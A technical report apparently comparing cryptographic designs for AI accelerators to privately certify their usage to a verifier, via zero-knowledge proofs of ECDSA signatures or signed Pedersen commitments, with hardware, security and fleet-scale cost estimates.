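The secure chips in phones support only older, standard signatures such as ECDSA. Frigo and shelat estimate that changing those layers of a phone takes about five years, so they kept ECDSA and redesigned the proof system to work with it.

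Frigo and shelat gave up very short proofs and quick verification, which other designers value, to reduce the prover's work. The shortest proofs also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret and must then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat consider this setup impractical with many issuers, and it would presumably be no easier for two rival states.

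Frigo and shelat's circuit computes modulo P-256's own prime p, so the coordinates don't have to be split into limbs. Other designers avoided this prime because proof systems rely on a fast Fourier-like transform, which works only if the field's size minus one is divisible by a large power of two. For P-256, p − 1 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. However, p² − 1 is divisible by 2^97, so Frigo and shelat run the transform in a larger field with p² elements. The transform takes about four times as long as in a convenient field of the same size, but this approach avoids the much larger overhead of emulating arithmetic modulo p in another field.

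The circuit also avoids the inverse of s, which would require arithmetic modulo q. It instead checks the ECDSA equation multiplied through by s, which is eG + rQ − sR = 0, where 0 is the identity. In the small example, 3G + 7Q − 9R = 3G + 49G − 90G = −38G, which is the identity because 38 is twice 19. A single loop handles all three terms, doubling the running point at each binary digit and adding one of eight combinations of G, Q and R from a table. The operator supplies the running point from every round as a hidden value, so the circuit can check all rounds in parallel.

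Many proof systems require the prover to commit to every intermediate value in the circuit. Frigo and shelat's prover commits only to the inputs and to the messages of a protocol called sumcheck, which makes the commitment 25 to 100 times smaller. Each layer of the circuit depends on the one before. Starting from the output, the prover and verifier use random numbers to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the inputs is left. The messages would reveal information, so the prover hides them in commitments and uses a second proof system, Ligero, to prove that a verifier would have accepted them. The random numbers can come from a hash function, so the two parties don't need to be online at the same time.

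In the 2024 paper, proving one signature takes 58.8 milliseconds on a single thread of an Intel Xeon server processor and 80.5 milliseconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone. Google's *Benchmarks* reports 16.7 milliseconds on one thread of an Apple M4 in October 2025 and attributes the speedup to improvements in the system, though the faster processor must account for part of it.

*Benchmarks Report* (2026) independently compares 15 other systems on an Apple M1 and finds that the fastest, Miden, proves an ECDSA signature in 346 milliseconds. Only two of the systems combine zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers, and Miden is not one of them. It does resist quantum computers, so it must lack zero knowledge or 128-bit security.

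| System | Proving time for one signature | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Winners of the 2024 competition (zkSecurity) | about 12 s, averaged over 50 | MacBook Pro |
| Frigo and shelat, 2024 | 0.059 s | Intel Xeon, one thread |
| The same system, 2025 (Google) | 0.017 s | Apple M4, one thread |
| Miden, 2026 (*Benchmarks Report*) | 0.35 s | Apple M1 |
| Barretenberg, 2026 (*Benchmarks Report*) | 1.14 s | Apple M1 |
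| ProveKit, 2026 (*Benchmarks Report*) | 2.35 s | Apple M1 |

*Benchmarks Report* does not cover Frigo and shelat's system, but it warns that developers tend to publish flattering figures for their own work. Google's figures come from ordinary hardware and a single thread, which makes them more credible than most. Outsiders can also build the system from the specification in *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026) and test it themselves.

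The 2024 timings assume about 86 bits of statistical security, so a false proof has roughly one chance in 2^86 of passing. This setting deserves more caution because an operator who takes the random numbers from a hash function can keep trying in private, and one with 100,000 accelerators can make a great many attempts. A stricter setting would enlarge the proof, which is already long. Frigo and shelat's proof for a simplified credential with two signatures is 291 kilobytes, while the shortest proofs in *Benchmarks Report* are about one kilobyte.

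Verification also takes longer. Google's verifier takes 10.4 milliseconds for one signature, while an ordinary check of a visible P-384 signature takes about 0.2 milliseconds in *p384-ecdsa-verify/graviola*.

### What a chip's reading would cost

These timings assume the hash e is public. If the reading can be guessed, e must stay hidden, so the circuit also has to compute it from the message. SHA-256, the hash function usually used with P-256, processes data in blocks. One block fits a message of up to 55 bytes, which is enough for an identity, an epoch, a sequence number and a reading. Google proves one block in 5.3 milliseconds, so proving a signed reading on P-256 should take about 22 milliseconds in total. Each additional signature in the same proof adds about 11 milliseconds, because some of the work is done once for all of them.

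Frigo and shelat compute the hash, e, in a separate circuit over a field suited to bit operations. The operator must prove that both circuits use the same e. The operator first commits to e and to half of a random key, and the verifier then supplies the other half. Both circuits compute a short check value from e and the complete key. If the operator had used a different hash in each circuit, the check values would almost certainly differ.

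The time also depends on the format of the message. A real driving licence of up to 2,231 bytes takes 1.15 seconds on the Xeon, mostly because of the hashing. The simplified credential, which has 183 bytes and every item at a fixed position, takes 0.33 seconds. A chip's reading could be even shorter.

Hiding the public key could take longer than hiding the signature. Proving a key's position in the list takes 17 hashes, each covering two blocks with SHA-256, or 34 blocks in total. Google needs 133 milliseconds for 33 blocks, about eight times as long as for the signature. However, the parties choose the list's hash function, so they can use one that suits proof circuits, such as Poseidon.

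All of Frigo and shelat's signature timings are for P-256, but their method should also work for P-384. For P-384's prime, p² − 1 is divisible by 2^33, a smaller power of two than for P-256 but enough for transforms far larger than the system needs. The loop would have 384 rounds instead of 256, and each multiplication would take about 2.25 times as many machine steps. Together these would multiply the work by about 3.4, raising the time per signature on the M4 from 17 milliseconds to roughly 55. The circuit would also need SHA-384 in place of SHA-256.

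Designing the chip to use a circuit-friendly signature would reduce the proving work much further. El Housni and colleagues need only 2,401 constraints for a scalar multiplication on Jubjub, a curve whose coordinates are in the circuit's own field, compared with 78,940 on P-256.

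## What does each design require of the chip?

A circuit-friendly signature would save the operator computation, but the manufacturer would have to add a new routine to the chip. The signed-commitment design would also save the operator computation and require a new routine. How much that design adds to the chip depends on what the security hardware in accelerators can already do.

### The parts list

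Both designs need a counter that the host cannot reset, a signing key that never leaves the chip, and a sequence number that survives a loss of power. The key is the closest to existing already. NVIDIA's H100 signs reports about its own state with an identity burned into the silicon (dotmagazine, 2026). Google's TPU v5p relies on Titan, a security chip for the whole server. If a separate chip such as Titan did the signing, the accelerator would have to send it the usage count, and the operator might tamper with the count on the way.

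The sequence number needs memory that the operator cannot reset to an earlier value. Some chips already have a small amount of such memory for rollback protection. Petrie and Aarne describe how these chips refuse firmware whose version number is lower than a value in secure memory. Firmware versions change rarely, so a manufacturer can record them in one-time fuses. An hourly sequence number changes 8,760 times a year, so it would need protected memory that the chip can rewrite.

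| Part | Signed-reading design | Signed-commitment design | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter that the host cannot reset | needed | needed | new firmware or silicon |
| Signing key and signature routine | needed | needed | present in chips that sign reports on their state |
| Sequence number | needed | needed | new firmware, perhaps new memory |
| Second generator, H | not needed | needed | a constant in firmware or silicon |
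| Two scalar multiplications and a point addition | not needed | needed | the signature engine if it accepts H, otherwise firmware or silicon |
| Blinding values | not needed | needed | a random number generator or a secret key |
| Private delivery to the operator | readings | readings and blinding values | encryption, or a connection only the operator can read |

The second generator, H, takes up almost no space, but the operator must not be able to change it. On an elliptic curve, a commitment is vG + rH. If the operator could replace H with kG for a known k, the chip would sign (v + rk)G, which is a commitment to v + rk with a blinding value of zero. An operator who could predict v and r could then choose k to make v + rk equal zero.

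### What a signature engine can already do

An ECDSA signature takes one scalar multiplication, kG, and a commitment takes two. Jawurek and colleagues point out that commitments can use the same elliptic curve as a meter's ECDSA hardware. The mathematics is therefore compatible, but firmware can only use the operations that the hardware offers.

Caliptra is an open design for a security block that manufacturers can build into their chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the intended devices and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies. According to CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification, the block's elliptic-curve engine uses the P-384 curve and offers four operations: key generation, signing, signature verification, and Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret. None of these operations is a commitment, though signature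 verification is very similar to one.

To verify a signature, the engine computes a multiple of G plus a multiple of the signer's public key. Firmware could pass in H as the public key, the blinding value r as the message hash, the reading v as the first half of the signature, and 1 as the second half. The engine would then compute rG + vH, which is a Pedersen commitment with the two generators swapped.

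The engine returns only the x-coordinate of the result. Every point C on the curve has a mirror image, −C, with the same x-coordinate, and −C is a commitment to −v. If the chip signed only the x-coordinate, the operator could present −C and subtract the chip's usage from the fleet's total instead of adding it. So the chip has to sign either the whole point or the x-coordinate and one more bit to identify which of the two points is correct.

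Firmware could also build the commitment from two other operations. Key generation derives a secret number r, the blinding value, from a seed and a nonce, and returns r with both coordinates of the point rG. Key exchange multiplies a chosen number by a chosen point, so it can compute vH, but it too returns only an x-coordinate. The firmware would have to work out the missing coordinate and add the two points itself. A future version of the engine that returned both coordinates of vH would remove most of that work.

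Other engines are more limited, such as the core described in Cryptech's *ecdsa384*, which multiplies only the standard base point, G. It can generate public keys and do part of a signature, but a manufacturer would need software or new silicon to compute a multiple of H. In software, computing vH would take 62 doublings instead of 384, because an hour's reading, v, fits in 62 bits at 10^15 operations a second.

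OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has a programmable coprocessor for arithmetic on large numbers. Its specification lists 256-bit registers, loops and branches, so a commitment would be another program for the coprocessor to run. OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN* reports 670,089 clock cycles for a scalar multiplication on P-256 and 704,126 for a complete ECDSA signature. The multiplication takes 95% of the signature's cycles, so a chip that can sign can already do most of the arithmetic a commitment needs.

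These figures and those in Microchip's *Performance* for an embedded security module give a rough idea of the time per reading. The last column is an estimate that adds the time for two scalar multiplications to the time for one signature. As the time for one scalar multiplication, it uses key generation on Caliptra and key agreement on Microchip's module, since each consists mainly of one.

| Security core | Curve | Signature alone | Commitment and signature |
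|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra at 400 MHz (CHIPS Alliance) | P-384 | 2.3 ms | about 6.9 ms |
| Security module at 150 MHz (Microchip) | P-384 | 7.2 ms | about 23 ms |
| Programmable coprocessor (OpenTitan) | P-256 | 0.70 million cycles | about 2.0 million cycles |

The signed-commitment design roughly triples the cryptographic work on the chip, but with hourly readings, Caliptra's engine would be busy for only about two millionths of the time. The main processor would do none of this work, so AI workloads would not slow down.

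### Measurements on much weaker hardware

Electricity meters have far less computing power than these security cores, and three groups have studied whether meters could handle the computation. *Designing Privacy-preserving Smart Meters with Low-cost Microcontrollers* (Molina-Markham, Danezis and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype built around an MSP430, a microcontroller that cost $3.30. The prototype produced a certified reading every 10 seconds. The weaker microcontrollers in meters installed at the time could produce one every 28 seconds.

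Those times cover the meter's work to certify a reading, but not the zero-knowledge proof of the bill that uses it. In the protocol by Rial and Danezis, the meter certifies a reading by committing to it and signing the commitment. If the prototype did both, the commitment alone took at most 10 seconds. Even the slower parts would spend less than 1% of their time certifying hourly readings.

*A Secure and Private Billing Protocol for Smart Metering* (Eccles and Halak, 2017) compares two protocols. In the simple protocol, the meter checks the supplier's signature on the prices, computes the bill and sends it. In the three-party protocol, the meter signs commitments, and a third device belonging to the customer computes the bill. Both assume that the meter resists tampering and that everyone trusts it.

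*Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* (2017), by the same two researchers, reports that one commitment took 71 seconds on a 700 MHz Raspberry Pi, while one signature took 2.2 milliseconds. On a desktop computer, the commitment still took 1.1 seconds.

Most of that gap comes from the choice of group. The signatures used an elliptic curve with 255-bit numbers, while the commitments used ordinary multiplication modulo a prime of 2,048 to 4,094 bits. Eccles and Halak also drew the blinding values from the full range up to that prime, which made the exponents 8 to 16 times longer than the 256 bits the group's order required. They did this because the combined blinding values grew too large during the protocol, but reducing them modulo the order would have given the same commitments. The MSP430 prototype certified a whole reading in a seventh of the 71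 seconds on a far weaker processor, so the 71 seconds are a poor guide to how long commitments have to take.

The difference in message size is harder to remove. The simple protocol sends 16 bytes, while a week's bill with 168 hourly commitments took 211,923 bytes in the implementation. The bill would still take at least 89,232 bytes with the same group. On the P-384 elliptic curve, each commitment takes 49 bytes, so 168 of them would take about 8 kilobytes.

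Jawurek and colleagues claim that their protocol needs no change to the meter's hardware and only small changes to its software. They timed it in Java on a laptop with a 2.53 GHz Intel processor, where making the commitments took little time. They did not time it on a meter, but argue that the security module, though much slower, has a whole day before the next run. The MSP430 results suggest that they were right about speed. However, their protocol requires the security module itself to make the commitments, so the hardware can stay the same only if the module accepts new firmware, and the same condition applies to accelerators.

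### Blinding values from a shared key

The chip can derive its blinding values from a key it shares with the operator, instead of drawing a random value for every reading. In electricity metering, the same method lets a customer recover lost blinding values. *Privacy-Preserving Metering with Low Overhead*, a Microsoft patent application (Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2012), uses it to save bandwidth. The meter signs a batch of commitments, such as the 48 from one day of half-hourly readings, and then discards them. It sends the supplier only the time slots, the encrypted readings and the signature. The customer's device downloads these, rebuilds the commitments, and sends them to the supplier with the bill and its proof. The supplier then checks the rebuilt commitments against the meter's signature.

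In the application's example, a time slot and an encrypted reading take 4 bytes each, and a commitment and a signature take 256 bytes each. A day's batch therefore takes 640 bytes, compared with 12,928 if the meter also sent the commitments.

Bandwidth matters for meters on slow links but hardly at all in a data centre, where a day of hourly P-384 commitments from one chip would take about 1.2 kilobytes. The technique helps accelerators more by reducing the private channel for blinding values to a single key exchange and by removing the chip's dependence on a random number generator for each commitment. If a faulty generator repeated a blinding value, the verifier could subtract one commitment from the other to get (v − v′)G, then find the difference between the two readings by a search. Derived blinding values do not repeat as long as the time slots don't, but they hide the readings only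 while the key stays secret.

Caliptra's key generation already works this way. The engine derives its secret number from a seed and a nonce by a standard method. A chip could therefore use the shared key as the seed and the epoch as the nonce, and the operator could repeat the calculation in software.

Besides electricity, Danezis and Kohlweiss list CPUs and GPUs among the resources that a meter could track, in a setting where a cloud customer proves that a bill is correct. The application describes this arrangement but reports no test of it.

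### Cryptographic hardware in a guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne's requirements for the flexHEG guarantee processor cover nearly everything on the parts list. The processor should have a secure random number generator, a reliable clock and public-key cryptography for signing certificates and checking updates. It should not leak secrets through its timing or power use. Petrie and Aarne suggest existing security processors could meet at least a minimal version of these requirements.

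The heaviest cryptographic load in their design comes from encrypting the data that moves between accelerators. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. They therefore want a dedicated encryption engine that uses AES-GCM, a standard method for encrypting data and detecting changes to it. This engine would not help with commitments, because AES-GCM does not use elliptic curves. But a few milliseconds of curve arithmetic each hour would add very little work for a processor designed for such a load.

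Petrie and Aarne also propose a safeguard against hidden flaws, in which three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. The processors should then derive their blinding values from a shared key, so that their commitments to the same reading match. If each processor drew its own random value, the commitments would differ and the comparison would fail.

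A manufacturer that needs to move quickly could instead use the small processors already on the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 of them, and that one group of them can access everything in the GPU. This would put the counter and the commitment routine on the same piece of silicon, making it harder for an operator to interfere with the signals between them.

### What someone has to certify

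The better argument against on-chip commitments is that they add to what must be trusted on the chip. The verifier cannot inspect a chip while it runs, so someone has to certify every routine in its trusted part, test it against physical attacks, and be confident that it will stay correct for as long as the chip is in use. Security modules in electricity meters are kept minimal for this reason.

Caliptra's security evaluations give an idea of the effort involved. NCC Group (2023), a security firm, reviewed Caliptra's code for Microsoft and produced a 71-page report. The hardware logic was not explicitly in scope, and the reviewers consulted it only when needed to understand the code. CHIPS Alliance separately tested whether the elliptic-curve engine's power consumption reveals secret data. Its evaluators recorded power consumption during 200,000 key generations and tens of thousands of signatures,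 then looked for statistical differences between groups of recordings.

This analysis excluded signature verification because it normally handles only public values. A manufacturer that used verification to make commitments would therefore send secret readings through the one routine that nobody had tested for leaks. That routine also appears to lack one of the chip's protections. To disguise a secret multiplier, Caliptra lengthens it from 384 to 576 bits with random data, which makes each multiplication take 50% longer. Verification takes only 1.35 times as long as key generation, even though it does two multiplications instead of one, which suggests that it skips this step.

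A leak from the commitment routine would matter mainly if the verifier has its own instruments in the data centre, or if strangers share the hardware. The operator is best placed to measure a chip's power consumption, but it receives the reading and the blinding value anyway. Only the signing key must be kept from the operator, and both designs use it in the same way.

Deliberate faults are more worrying. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which a brief change in voltage makes a chip accept firmware that it should reject. A fault that set the reading to zero just before the commitment would give the operator a genuine signature on a commitment to zero. The same fault would be equally useful just before signing in the signed-reading design, but the commitment routine gives an attacker a few more milliseconds in which to cause it.

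One advantage of on-chip commitments is that the routine is small and never varies. It evaluates one formula with two constants and takes no instructions from outside. Jawurek and colleagues contrast their "very simple" module with an earlier proposal, in which the module had to obtain signed tariffs and calculate the bill. The meter in Eccles and Halak's simple protocol has to do much the same, and flexHEG's guarantee processor must run general-purpose programs. Compared with these, a commitment routine adds little to certify, especially on a chip that already contains a tested scalar multiplication. It adds much more on a chip like Cryptech's, whose engine cannot multiply H.

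The requirement to stay correct over the chip's life is harder to meet. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which would break both ECDSA and the binding property of Pedersen commitments. Manufacturers are already preparing to replace the signatures. Microsoft reports that Caliptra 2.1 supports ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In the signed-reading design, the chip could switch to ML-DSA and the operator could replace the proof system, which runs on ordinary computers. In the signed-commitment design, an operator with a quantum computer could still open a correctly signed commitment to any number, so the chip would need a different kind of commitment as well as new signatures.

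A programmable core could probably make this change and still run fast enough for metering. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* first optimises quantum-resistant algorithms in software on the existing coprocessor, then proposes new hardware for high performance, which an hourly reading does not need. A future quantum computer could not falsify a total that the verifier had already accepted. Since Petrie and Aarne expect accelerators to drop out of frontier use within about four years of the next generation's launch, a manufacturer could plan the change for a later generation of chips, provided quantum computers do not arrive sooner.

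## What does each design cost for a large fleet?

If each chip in the fleet of 100,000 accelerators signs one reading a day, the claim for a 30-day month covers 3 million readings. That falls to 100,000 if each chip instead signs one cumulative reading at the end of the month. Nobody has timed either design on accelerators, so the estimates below scale up measured speeds for single signatures and small batches.

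### Signed commitments: a long list and simple arithmetic

On a 256-bit curve, each record in this design takes about 113 bytes: a 33-byte commitment, a 64-byte signature, and about 16 bytes for the chip's identity, the epoch and the sequence number. The verifier therefore receives 339 MB for daily readings or 11.3 MB for monthly ones. On P-384, a record takes 161 bytes, and the totals rise to 483 MB and 16 MB.

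Most of the verifier's time goes into checking signatures. At 0.2 milliseconds for an ordinary P-384 check, one processor core needs ten minutes for 3 million signatures and 20 seconds for 100,000. *gECC* (2025), a software framework for elliptic-curve cryptography, checks 4.37 million signatures a second on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, using a 256-bit curve called SM2. At that rate, checking the 3 million signatures from a month of daily readings takes 0.7 seconds.

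The verifier then multiplies the commitments together, which takes 2,999,999 group multiplications for daily readings and 99,999 for monthly ones. On an elliptic curve, each multiplication is a single point addition. A signature check contains several hundred steps of this kind, so the 3 million additions take a second or two. Unpacking the commitments takes longer, because the 33-byte form holds one coordinate and one extra bit, and the verifier must compute a square root modulo p to recover the other coordinate. That is perhaps a tenth of the work of a signature check, or about a minute for 3 million commitments.

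The range proof's size and checking time don't depend on the number of chips. For each of the 87 binary digits of L − T, the operator sends a commitment and a standard proof consisting of four numbers, which the verifier checks with about four scalar multiplications. On P-384, the whole range proof is about 21 kilobytes and takes about as long to check as 174 signatures, or 35 milliseconds. Newer range proofs are shorter, but using one would save little.

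If each chip signed its 30 daily commitments as one list, like the electricity meter in Jawurek and colleagues' protocol, daily readings would need 100,000 signatures a month, the same as monthly readings, instead of 30 times as many. The data would shrink to about 107 MB. But a chip that failed on day 29 would leave no signed record of the month.

### Signed readings: billions of constraints

Checking one P-256 signature takes about 294,000 constraints in gnark, so 100,000 signatures take about 29 billion and 3 million take about 880 billion. A P-384 signature takes about 564,000 constraints, which raises these totals to about 56 billion and 1.7 trillion.

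An operator could not prove this as one statement. In common proof systems, a circuit has roughly one hidden 32-byte value per constraint, so storing the values alone would take 940 GB for monthly readings and 28 TB for daily ones. Provers need much more memory because they also store keys and intermediate results. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable batch verification of ECDSA for blockchain using IVC*, ran a proof system called Marlin on a circuit of 1,508,136 constraints, the size of one signature check by an older method. The run took 19.46 seconds and 9.76 GB of memory on an eight-core virtual machine. At the same memory per constraint, the 29 billion constraints for monthly readings would need about 190 TB.

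In *batch ecdsa secp256r1*, an older circuit, proving two P-256 signatures in a single statement required 2.5 million constraints and 165 seconds on a 16-core server. Proving sixteen required 10.1 million constraints, a 5.56 GB proving key, and 1,553 seconds. The circuit was four times as large but took more than nine times as long to prove, probably in part because the server had only 32 GB of memory and used its disk for the rest.

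Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) find the same limit for proofs of AI computations in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reporting that memory capacity limits a prover before the speed of moving data does. They cite a system that proves one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters. It allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total but runs on a single 80 GB GPU, because it works through the model one layer at a time. A statement about a fleet is even easier to divide, because the chips' signatures are independent of one another.

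### Splitting the statement

A circuit the size of the one Liu and colleagues ran through Marlin can check five signatures at gnark's count per signature. The operator could split the 100,000 monthly readings into 20,000 groups of five and prove the groups one after another or on many machines at once, using under 10 GB of memory for each proof. Each proof would identify the part of the chip list it covers and include a commitment to the subtotal. The subtotals must stay hidden because they would reveal each group's chip use to the verifier.

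At Marlin's speed of about 77,500 constraints a second, this takes 4.4 days on one eight-core machine for monthly readings and 132 days for daily ones. A hundred such machines would finish the monthly readings in about an hour.

Splitting alone doesn't help the verifier. A Marlin proof is 0.73 KB and takes 6.74 milliseconds to check, so 20,000 of them total 14.6 MB and take more than two minutes. In the signed-commitment design, the verifier receives 11.3 MB and needs 20 seconds.

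The operator can fix this by combining the proofs recursively. Checking a proof is a computation, so the operator can write the check as a circuit and prove that it succeeded. One combining proof might show that the operator knows valid proofs for ten adjoining stretches of the list, and that their subtotals add up to a new committed subtotal. The operator then combines the resulting proofs in the same way, until a single proof covers the whole list and shows that the total is at most L. Because the stretches must adjoin, the operator can't leave out a chip when combining proofs. With ten proofs to a group, 20,000 pieces need 2,000 + 200 + 20 + 2 + 1 = 2,223 combining proofs. If each takes as long as an original piece, combining adds about 11% to the work.

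That assumption looks reasonable. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes a system that proves statements for individual Ethereum account owners and combines the proofs into batches. On a laptop GPU, an owner's proof needs at most 11.4 GiB of memory and a batch proof 14.5 GiB, so a combining step is somewhat larger than an ordinary one but of the same order of magnitude.

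### Folding signatures together

Liu and colleagues use folding, which takes less computation than checking a proof at every step. Folding merges two claims about the same circuit into one claim of the same size, and the prover makes a proof only at the end.

Suppose that a circuit has one constraint, a × b = c, and that the prover has two solutions, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The prover multiplies the second solution by a random weight, say 10, and adds it to the first, which gives a = 42, b = 53 and c = 206. But 42 × 53 is 2,226, not 206, because multiplying the sums also produces cross terms. The folded claim therefore has a looser form, a × b = u × c + E. Here u is 1 plus the weight, or 11, and the prover computes the correction E from the two solutions as 10 × (2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 6 − 20) = −40. The looser equation holds, since 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226.

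If the prover had claimed that 2 × 3 = 7, c would be 207 and E would be −50, so the right-hand side would be 2,227 and the folded claim would fail. A cheating prover could make up the difference by choosing a different correction. To prevent this, the prover must commit to both solutions and to the bracket in E before it learns the random weight.

The prover can keep folding in more solutions while storing only the latest folded claim. Without a further check, however, the final proof shows only that the prover folded some number of valid signatures, which may not be the ones it was supposed to check. Liu and colleagues prevent this by hashing every signature into a running chain, which the verifier recomputes. Instead of a hash chain, a fleet operator would carry the last position in the chip list and the hidden running total from one step to the next. Each step would have to start at the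 next position on the list, which would also stop the operator from counting a chip twice.

Folding saved a lot of time and memory in their test. Without it, their prover could handle at most 2,048 signatures in 16 GB of memory. Proving that batch took 776 seconds and more than 10 GB, and verifying the proof took 21 seconds. With folding, proving the same batch took less than 1 GB and between 45 and 248 seconds, depending on how many signatures the prover handled in each step. The proof was 9 to 10 kilobytes and took 87 to 440 milliseconds to check.

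At the fastest setting, each signature takes 22 milliseconds on one virtual machine with a laptop processor. The total time grows in proportion to the number of signatures, so 100,000 would take 37 minutes and 3 million about 18 hours.

Part of this speed comes from the curve. Liu and colleagues check secp256k1 signatures in a proof system whose arithmetic uses the same prime, which reduces each signature check to about 4,000 constraints. Folding this way needs a matching pair of curves, and they call finding suitable pairs a significant challenge, so a chip that signs on P-384 might not have one. Their signatures and messages are also public, so the verifier can hash each message outside the proof, but in the signed-reading design the operator has to do it inside.

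Proving hashes has become fast. Rothblum, writing for the proof company Succinct, reports that the Flock prover can prove 42,100 blocks of SHA-256 a second on one core. If each reading takes one block, proving the hashes for 3 million readings takes 71 seconds. If the operator also hides which keys are its own, proving their positions in the list takes 34 blocks per chip, or another 81 seconds for the fleet. These times rely on the developer's own speed figure, and the operator would still have to link the hash proofs to the signature proofs.

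| Basis of the estimate | Machine | 100,000 signatures | 3 million signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older circuit (*batch ecdsa secp256r1*) | server, 16 cores | 112 days | 9.2 years |
| gnark's count at Marlin's speed (Liu and colleagues) | virtual machine, 8 cores | 4.4 days | 132 days |
| Folding on a matching curve (Liu and colleagues) | virtual machine, 8 cores | 37 minutes | 18 hours |
| Credential prover (Google) | Apple M4, one thread | 25 minutes | 12.5 hours |

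The last row assumes that each additional signature and its hash take about 15 milliseconds, even in large batches. It is the only row based on a system that already hides both the signature and the message, but the proofs are long and the operator would still have to combine them. On P-384, the times in that row would roughly triple.

Ethereum provides a rough check on these numbers, because every ordinary transaction carries an ECDSA signature. A new block appears every 12 seconds, and Succinct claims in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* to prove whole blocks as fast as they appear. If a block holds 200 transactions, 16 GPUs are proving about 17 signatures a second along with everything else the transactions do. At that rate, 3 million signatures would take about 50 hours, or 800 GPU-hours, though a purpose-built circuit should need less.

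### The closest old measurement

Rial and Danezis are the only team in this literature to have timed adding up commitments and proving a statement about every reading side by side. They ran their two billing protocols on one core of an Intel Xeon server processor, with 1,000 meter readings. The fast protocol only adds up commitments, while the general one needs a zero-knowledge proof for each reading. At 2,048-bit security, they measured the following.

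| | General protocol | Fast protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Readings proved per second | 24.4 | 242,681 |
| Readings verified per second | 11.3 | 28,409 |
| Size for 1,000 readings | about 10.6 MB | about 250 KB |

The fast protocol, which adds up readings, was about 10,000 times as fast as the general protocol for the prover and 2,500 times as fast for the verifier. At the same rates, the general protocol would take 34 hours to prove 3 million accelerator readings and three days to verify them, and would send 32 GB. The fast protocol would take 12 seconds to prove them and under two minutes to verify them, and would send 750 MB. Rial and Danezis estimated that using an elliptic curve with 160-bit numbers would reduce the data the fast protocol sends for 1,000 readings to about 20 kilobytes.

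The comparison fits the two accelerator designs only loosely, because the meter's signatures were visible in both protocols, so the slow one did not prove that hidden meter signatures were valid. For each reading, it proved that the supplier had signed the line of the tariff that applied, that the reading lay within that line's range, and that the price was the right product. The supplier also used a type of signature designed for such proofs, which ECDSA is not. Rial and Danezis sketch a variant in which the meter signs plain readings and the customer proves possession of the hidden signatures, but they did not time it and say only that it requires proofs of more signatures.

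The old figures also overstate the verifier's share of the work in a modern system. Verifying took about twice as long as proving because the prover could use tables computed in advance and the verifier could not. Each reading also had its own proof, so the verifier's work grew with the number of readings. Recursion and folding remove that growth, so the old ratio for the verifier no longer applies, but the large ratio for the prover still does.

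### Who pays, and how much

With combined proofs, the designs put the work on opposite sides.

| | Signed commitments | Signed readings, combined proof |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent, monthly readings | 11.3 MB | about 10 KB |
| Data sent, daily readings | 339 MB | about 10 KB |
| Verifier's time, monthly readings | about 20 seconds | under 1 second |
| Verifier's time, daily readings | about 11 minutes | under 1 second |
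| Operator's proving time, monthly readings | under 1 second | 37 minutes to 4.4 days |
| Operator's proving time, daily readings | under 1 second | 18 hours to 132 days |

The right-hand column is based on the two estimates from Liu and colleagues' measurements and on the assumption that the final proof is as short as theirs. Proofs can be long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prover for language-model outputs. Its proof for one 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

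Proving adds little to the operator's cost of running the fleet. In a 30-day month, 100,000 accelerators run for 72 million accelerator-hours. Proving a month of daily readings, 3 million in all, takes about 3,200 hours on an eight-core machine at Marlin's speed. Even if each of those hours cost as much as an accelerator-hour, which is an overestimate, the proof would add 0.004% to the cost of the fleet. With monthly readings, it would add 0.00015%.

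The prices in Spheron's *DFlash Block Diffusion Speculative Decoding on GPU Cloud* imply that an hour on an NVIDIA H100 cost about $2 in April 2026. At that price, the fleet costs $144 million a month and the proof of daily readings about $6,300. Using the old circuit from *batch ecdsa secp256r1* would raise the proof's cost to about $160,000, or 0.11% of the fleet's cost. Proving hourly readings, of which there are 72 million a month, would cost about 0.1% of the fleet's cost at Marlin's speed. Proving cost is therefore too small to be a reason to choose one design over the other, even if these estimates are off by a factor of ten.

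Proving the AI work itself with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Metering avoids this because the proof covers one signature per chip per day or month, however many operations the chip did in that time.

The operator could also use its own accelerators for part of the proving. *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two operations that take up most of a typical prover's time to Google's TPUs. An eight-chip TPU system reached up to 10 times the throughput of an NVIDIA V100 on one operation and about the same throughput on the other, which is modest for eight recent chips against one GPU from 2017. Accelerators may not be the bottleneck, however. In the Ethereum migration system, a GPU serving three provers at once was busy only 27% of the time because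 CPU cores and system memory set the limit.

The deadline for proving the readings matters more than the cost. The operator can prove daily readings as they arrive, which spreads the work over the month. Cumulative readings all arrive at the end of the month, so the operator would need enough machines to prove them before the claim is due.

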